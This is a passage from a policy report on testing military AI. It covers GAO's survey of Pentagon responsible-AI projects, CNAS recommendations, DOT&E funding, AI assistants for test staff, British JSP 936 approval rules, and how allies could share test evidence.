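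The loss may harm new defence companies as much as it harms journalists. An engineer at a start-up without access cards can no longer use the official site to learn how earlier drones failed, and may repeat a mistake that DOT&E described ten years ago.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for what it calls responsible AI. They cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. For its October 2026 study, GAO asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main results:

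- Four officials said that their project had no requirements aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, while seven expected monitoring.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.
- Nine of the organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

The first result is the most worrying for testers, but the four systems may still have been tested. A project may have a good limit on false alarms that nobody linked to the tenets, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, also said that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

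GAO warned against generalising from the survey because it did not choose the projects at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from 12% to 74% of all the Pentagon's AI projects. Officials filled in the survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed.

The Responsible AI Division, the part of CDAO that supports this work, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By then the department had counted 378 AI projects, or 126 for each person in the division. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the remaining posts while CDAO was restructuring. The services do most of the work themselves, but they wanted more help. A council through which they share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of the ten organisations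 told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during that time.

Of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rejects that choice in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), arguing that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should count as the same thing. He is right about much of testing. A detector that fails at night endangers civilians and misses enemy trucks, so a commander has two reasons to want it tested at night. The two aims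 conflict when a test delays a system that is already good enough for a limited job, though task-based certification would reduce the delay.

### What CNAS recommended

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made eight recommendations in *Safe and Effective* (2025), shortly before the DOT&E cuts. The report covers design and contracts as well as testing. By late 2026, Pentagon practice matched some of the recommendations, though not necessarily because of CNAS.

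| CNAS recommendation | Closest practice or evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identify systems that need special testing by their characteristics, not by a broad definition of AI | The weapons directive sorts systems by who selects the target |
| Make suppliers disclose which parts use AI | Suppliers' models still lack transparency, the Air Force told GAO |
| Put operators beside developers early | The Air Force does this in its decision experiments |
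| Make systems explain themselves to operators early | Guidance recommends recording a system's reasoning, but resources are short |
| Turn responsible-AI principles into measurable criteria | Four of GAO's ten projects had no aligned requirements |
| Give testers shared, validated simulation tools | Shared tools exist for vision models, while the joint simulated range is still a proposal |
| Keep revising measures with testers and operators | Guidance on autonomous systems favours continuous testing |
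| Adapt test safety rules to machines with nobody aboard | Onboard monitors allow bolder tests |

The Pentagon has made most progress on steps that a single programme can take alone, such as seating developers beside operators. Disclosure requires contract terms that suppliers may resist, and shared simulators need an owner and a budget. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the GAO study, adds that the Marine Corps could not get responsible-AI tools on its classified systems. Test teams that have to work on such systems would get little use from shared tools that aren't available there.

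CNAS's disclosure proposal deserves priority because it takes little effort and helps every later test. If a supplier doesn't disclose that a learned model sets a drone's search pattern, testers may treat the pattern as fixed code and retest it only lightly after an update.

### Budgets and legal duties

The Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation in fiscal 2027. Most of that is for developing weapons, so the total is a poor measure of whether testers have enough money.

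The report of a plan to cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds in 2027 also comes from the Responsible Statecraft article that Lebanon 24 relayed, and is best treated as unconfirmed. Any such percentage depends on the starting point. Warren and Norcross put the reduction that followed the 2025 order at almost 80%, yet HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation* lists a fiscal 2026 request of $133.5 million for one of the office's budget lines.

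A deep cut would be hard to reconcile with the defence authorization act for 2026. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for research contracts that support it. But the act does not define "enough", so the requirement may have little effect unless Congress compares each request with the office's workload. DOT&E was analysing that workload in June 2026.

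GAO raised three questions for Congress:

- whether to write the faster acquisition route into DOT&E's legal duties
- whether its deputy directors should be senior executives again
- whether the department should have its own store of test data

A data store would help the most offices, because developmental testers and the services could use it too. It would also let testers compare a new version's results with those of earlier versions without asking a contractor. Writing the faster route into law would do more for independence, but only with more staff, because adding the other 95 or so efforts to the list of 173 would give each of the 45 posts about six programmes.

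The Senate's proposed robotics command could test equipment quickly and with experienced users, but testing would be less independent because the command would be judging equipment it wants to field.

Some money goes to test technology. HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* describes a project to make better use of radio frequencies on test ranges, partly by adapting mobile phone technology to send data from aircraft. This could help testers receive logs from cognitive instrumentation during a flight.

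### AI assistants for test staff

Warren and Norcross asked how DOT&E would measure its performance, including any staff duties that AI might take on. In ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Michael gives an example, saying that an official could load the relevant papers into an AI system and produce a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, told a short-staffed team with a report to write to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", referring to the Pentagon's AI portal.

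Michael's numbers illustrate what he thinks is possible and don't come from a trial. They also seem to leave out much of the checking. If a report makes 500 factual claims and an officer needs six minutes to check each one, checking takes 50 hours and the whole job takes 55, which would still be a large saving. If each check takes 20 minutes because the assistant doesn't cite its sources, the job takes about 172 hours and the saving nearly disappears. An assistant for testers should therefore link every claim to a page in the original document.

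**Searching past reports** is the most natural use of an AI assistant at DOT&E. The Pentagon's reason for closing the archive implies that AI can find patterns of weakness in it, and the office's staff could use AI the same way on the secure network. Suppose 12 old reports are relevant to an officer's question about drones that lost satellite navigation. If the assistant returns 20 reports, nine of them relevant, the officer will soon discard the 11 irrelevant ones but won't know about the three it missed. To measure such misses, specialists have to label a sample of the archive first.

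**Drafting a test plan** is riskier because the worst errors are omissions. An AI assistant can turn a list of requirements into test conditions, measures and a schedule, and check that it has covered them all. But if the requirements mention jamming and not false navigation signals, the draft may omit the false signals too. An electronic warfare specialist would probably notice the gap, but an officer who has just taken over the programme might not, and the plan's fluent wording would make it harder to see.

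**Analysing data** is easier to check. Before using an assistant's code on real results, the team can run it on simulated results with a known answer. For example, it could simulate 1,000 test programmes for a system that fails 5% of the time and use the code to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence for each one. The limit should be 5% or higher in at least about 950 of them. If it falls below 5% in 300, the code is wrong. The simulated data should include repeated runs by the same crews, because a common mistake is to treat such runs as independent.

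### Whether assistants can replace lost experts

An AI assistant could make up for some of the lost time. With 3.8 programmes per post instead of 2.1, each person has about 1.8 times as many to cover. If half the work is reading and writing, and an assistant makes that half five times faster, even counting the time spent checking its output, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 5 = 0.6 of the original time. Each person could then cover about 1.7 times as many programmes, which is nearly enough, but these assumptions are generous. The other half of the work includes watching tests and questioning engineers, which an assistant can't speed up much.

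Replacing knowledge is harder because someone has to recognise the assistant's mistakes. A trial should therefore compare newcomers who have the assistant with specialists and with newcomers who don't have it.

A test office could use 20 finished programmes in which testing or service had revealed, say, 100 serious faults in total. Specialists, newcomers and newcomers with an AI assistant would each write test plans using only the documents that existed before the tests. Judges who didn't know which group had written each plan would count the faults it would have exposed. If the specialists' plans exposed 80, the newcomers' 50 and the assisted newcomers' 70, the assistant would have closed two-thirds of the gap. The judges should look separately at the faults that only the specialists caught, because these may be the dangerous ones.

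The office would have to choose the programmes carefully. DOT&E's annual reports were public for years, so a commercial model's training data may include the faults testers eventually found. The model would then do well on the old programmes by reproducing those findings, but much worse on a new weapon. Programmes whose results never became public would give a fairer test, provided the assistant can run on a classified network.

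The choice of model can also affect independence. A model should not draft the plan for testing an agent that runs on the same model, because its plan may leave out the situations that the agent handles badly. It would be safer to use a different supplier's model and have a person add test conditions before seeing the draft.

Test offices could be using AI routinely to search archives and draft everyday documents well before 2029, since Michael says that 1.5 million Pentagon staff had used the portal by June 2026. Using AI to analyse data, with its results checked, could follow soon after. Leaving an assistant and a non-specialist to plan tests of weapons that could kill friendly troops or civilians is unlikely to be sound by 2031. Newcomers may also learn less if an assistant writes their first plans. To have experienced electronic warfare and autonomy specialists in post by the end of the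 decade, the Pentagon would probably have to start hiring and training them in the 2027 and 2028 budgets.

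## Britain, Australia and international proposals: sharing test standards

Few countries can afford test ranges and specialist staff on the American scale, and many buy equipment that another country has already tested. They could field it sooner and more cheaply if they could rely on those results. But first they need to know what the foreign testers measured and under what conditions, and have some reason to trust the results.

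### What experts from rival states agreed

In December 2024 a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper with 22 recommended practices for testing military AI. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), they developed it over nearly two years in a "track 2" dialogue, in which participants don't speak for their governments. Earlier meetings had brought together academics and former military, diplomatic and intelligence officials, some of them from Russia.

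Unofficial talks can go into more detail than official ones. In May 2024 American and Chinese envoys held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial meeting, held at about the same time, as deeper than the official talks. That meeting may have belonged to a different series from the one that produced the white paper.

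Most of the 22 practices match what the Pentagon already advises, such as testing continuously and testing the whole system with its operators. A fuller version of the list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), contains some more demanding ones:

- Test a system again before every move to a different operational environment.
- Find out how well operators can supervise the system under operational conditions.
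- Keep the errors of generative AI in weapon control and critical decision aids within "negligible limits", and specify those limits.
- Consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, including whether an investigation should extend beyond the country concerned.

The proposal on incidents would change practice the most, because militaries can otherwise keep accidents such as the US Navy's boat collision to themselves.

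The experts gave no number for "negligible", no sample sizes and no confidence levels, all of which a test director would need. They also proposed no procedure for one state to check or accept another's results. They asked states to consider publishing their documentation standards and their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test should be, but not their test results, so two countries could follow all 22 practices and still have no results to compare.

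No government signed the paper, so it does not bind defence ministries. The experts suggest only that governments consider which practices could become binding. The paper is useful mainly as a draft for official negotiators and as evidence that specialists from rival states can agree on what good testing involves. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* is another such draft, and it also came from two years of talks between Chinese, American and other experts.

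### What governments have endorsed

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Under its testing clause, states should test military AI rigorously for its specified uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should also check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, including Britain and Australia but not China. The declaration is not legally binding, sets no thresholds and does not commit states to sharing test results.

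Even general pledges have since become harder to agree on. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a joint declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. In the next few years, agreements between pairs or small groups of allies look more promising than a global standard.

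### Who approves military AI in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets more concrete rules, tying the level of approval to the risk that remains once safeguards are working.

| Remaining risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
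| Major | A body that covers the whole of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry calls these ethical risks. Its ethical principles include reliability, so a detector that often mistakes buses for trucks would count as one. Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary an annual statement backed by auditable evidence.

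A project team must show that its AI works throughout the operating envelope, including at the edges, and that it behaves safely when conditions fall outside it. A separate verification team checks the model on data kept apart from the training data, like the independent dataset in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). After an update, the team must test old behaviours as well as new ones and monitor performance in service. The risk owners, who answer for the consequences if the system fails, judge whether the evidence is good enough.

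Unlike the American rules, JSP 936 doesn't separate developmental from operational testing, and it has no equivalent of DOT&E. It doesn't require the verification team to work outside the organisation that wants the system, and the risk owner may be under pressure to field it. The British system does make clear who accepted the risk, and it sends the most serious cases to people senior enough to refuse.

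It is uncertain how well this works in practice. The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished when it appeared. Cockburn and Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary. A foreign supplier also can't easily see how a British team would rate its product, because the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing risk, is unavailable to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for British AI project teams.

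Two newer tools could help countries share test evidence. Britain's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook with templates for model cards, short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that system cards do the same for the complete system. An ally that received both cards could at least see what the original team had tested. The centre's AI Model Arena, where suppliers can have their models assessed, went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

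### British plans for ranges and data

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, sets out a plan to reform British defence testing, called Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE). It contains no approval rules. The ministry first published the concept in 2024, arguing that British ranges won't be able to cope with the systems of the 2030s because satellites can watch live trials, engineers can't easily reproduce a crowded and jammed radio environment, and routine live tests of many connected systems would cost too much.

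The proposed solution is to combine simulation, test ranges, and measurements from exercises and operations, and to store the data so that other teams can find and reuse it. Allies already have some of what they would need to share tests. Britain has a multinational simulation network and aligns its list of modelling standards with NATO's. An Australian drone model that met those standards could, in principle, run in a British simulation without being rewritten.

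Funding and dates are less certain. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Test and Evaluation* presents the initiatives "without prejudice or commitment". *The Ministry of Defence Test and Evaluation Transformation Programme*, also from the ministry, describes a ten-year programme ending in 2030. But in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Defence* page, a minister expects the common technical and commercial foundations by the early 2030s, with funding still to be settled. Any delay would push these foundations beyond 2031.

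### Australia and NATO

The Australian Department of Defence's 2021 *Defence Test and Evaluation Strategy* sets out what Australian testing should look like by 2030. It treats testing as a task that runs from a system's first concept to its disposal, but an ally could not use such a general principle to judge whether a particular result is reliable.

In an April 2023 trial in England, Britain, Australia and the United States operated drones and ground vehicles together. The governments reported that they had exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. The trial showed that allies can exchange models quickly, but sharing test evidence takes longer because a retrained model is a new test article and must be tested again.

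NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024, according to JSP 936. Britain planned to use the standard in later versions of its own rules. This report treats the standard as proposed. A certificate would be useful to a buyer only if it stated the software version and operating envelope as well as the system's name.

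### Buying a drone tested elsewhere

Suppose the British Army wants a reconnaissance drone for its troops in Estonia, and the drone's truck detector has passed its tests in Australia. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only to the extent that the item tested, the conditions, the samples and the measures match real use. In this case the detector may be identical, but Estonia's snow and spruce forest differ from the conditions in the Australian tests.

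| Australian evidence | What Britain can do with it |
|---|---|
| Resistance to vibration and rain | Accept it for the same version of the drone |
| Effect of blur and sensor noise on the detector | Accept it if the camera, computer and model are the same |
| Trucks found on open ground in dry daylight | Accept it after a short check |
| Battery life | Repeat the test in the cold |
| Trucks found in woodland | Repeat part of the test among local trees |
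| Trucks found in snow and low winter light | Run new tests |
| False alarms and stated confidence | Repeat the test, because local objects and the share of real targets differ |
| Performance with operators and radios | Repeat the test with British crews and equipment |
| Legal review and flight rules | Redo the work under British and Estonian rules |
| Jamming limits, successful attacks and training images | Ask for them, but expect Australia to withhold some |

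How Australia reports its results affects how much testing Britain has to repeat. Suppose the detector found 96% of trucks on open ground and 85% in woodland, and that 90% of the Australian trials took place on open ground. Its overall score would be 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.85, or about 95%. A buyer who received only that figure would learn very little about how well the detector would perform in Estonia.

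With the separate figures, the army can work out what it still needs to know. If it expects 30% of trucks on open ground, 40% in woodland and 30% in snow, the share found will be

0.3 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.3 × *r* = 0.628 + 0.3*r*,

where *r* is the unknown share found in snow. The result could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. If the army requires 85% overall, the detector must find at least 74% of the trucks in snow.

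If the detector finds 85% of trucks in snow, a trial with about 90 independent trucks in those conditions has an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it meets the 74% minimum. To prove the overall requirement from scratch with the same chance of success, the army would need nearly 700 trucks spread across all three conditions. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because it treats the Australian figures as exact and assumes that the detector works as well among spruce as among eucalyptus. Testing the detector on a few dozen trucks in Estonian woodland would be a sensible check on the assumption about spruce.

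JSP 936 allows this kind of reuse on certain conditions. The British team must have the same confidence in bought AI as in its own, and the responsible officer must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy. The risk owner must also have enough information about a model's assumptions and known errors before the team reuses it. If Britain installs its own computer in the drone, the team must analyse the differences from the tested version and show that the detector still works. If Australia later updates the model, Britain will need to know what changed.

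### When the seller keeps results secret

Some evidence may never reach the buyer. Under JSP 936, a model built from classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. If Australia has a similar rule, it may be unable to hand over the detector in a form that British engineers can inspect. The ministry therefore tells teams to check foreign export controls on data and models, and to consider access to both when writing the contract.

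A blind test could fill part of the gap. Australia would supply the detector in a sealed computer, and Britain would run it on images that Australia never sees. Britain would get a score without seeing the training data, and Australia could not tune the detector to the British images. But Britain might not learn why the detector missed a truck, and it would find only the weaknesses that its own images exposed.

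Troops need some of this information even if they never see the test report. Helmer and colleagues say that how testers communicate results to users is key to decisions about risk. Australia could warn that the detector is unreliable in freezing fog without revealing the images behind this finding. A warning about a paint pattern that hides trucks is harder to give, because an enemy who learned of it could copy the pattern within days.

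### Which information is safe to share

The risk of a leak grows with the number of countries that hold a secret. If ten allies each independently had a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be about 64%. Australia therefore has good reason to share details of a specific weakness only with the countries that operate the drone.

Methods are much safer to share. An enemy gains little from learning that allied testers measure detection at five levels of haze, while a common scale lets Britain read an Australian result without guessing what "heavy haze" meant. Publishing criteria still carries some risk, because an enemy could notice that nobody tests for smoke, but allies and researchers could also notice and ask for the missing test.

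Allies should be more careful about sharing one set of test images, because suppliers would learn to build models that pass it and every country would have the same blind spots. If one test set has a 70% chance of exposing a certain fault, and two countries each build such a set independently, the chance that at least one exposes the fault is 91%. The best arrangement is probably a common format and common measures, with separate national images that developers never see. The countries would also have to tell each other when a system fails, so that both benefit.

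A shortage of qualified staff could be a bigger obstacle to sharing test standards than secrecy. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that several factors limit both the supply of independent AI assurance services and the demand for them. A country without enough qualified assessors might accept a foreign certificate because nobody is available to question it.

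Close allies could routinely share model and system cards by 2029 to 2031, since this requires little more than agreement on what to record. Joint simulation may also become routine for some programmes, because Britain already has the network and standards to build on. Even NATO members are unlikely to accept each other's approvals automatically for AI that selects targets, because each government remains legally responsible for how its own forces use the weapon.
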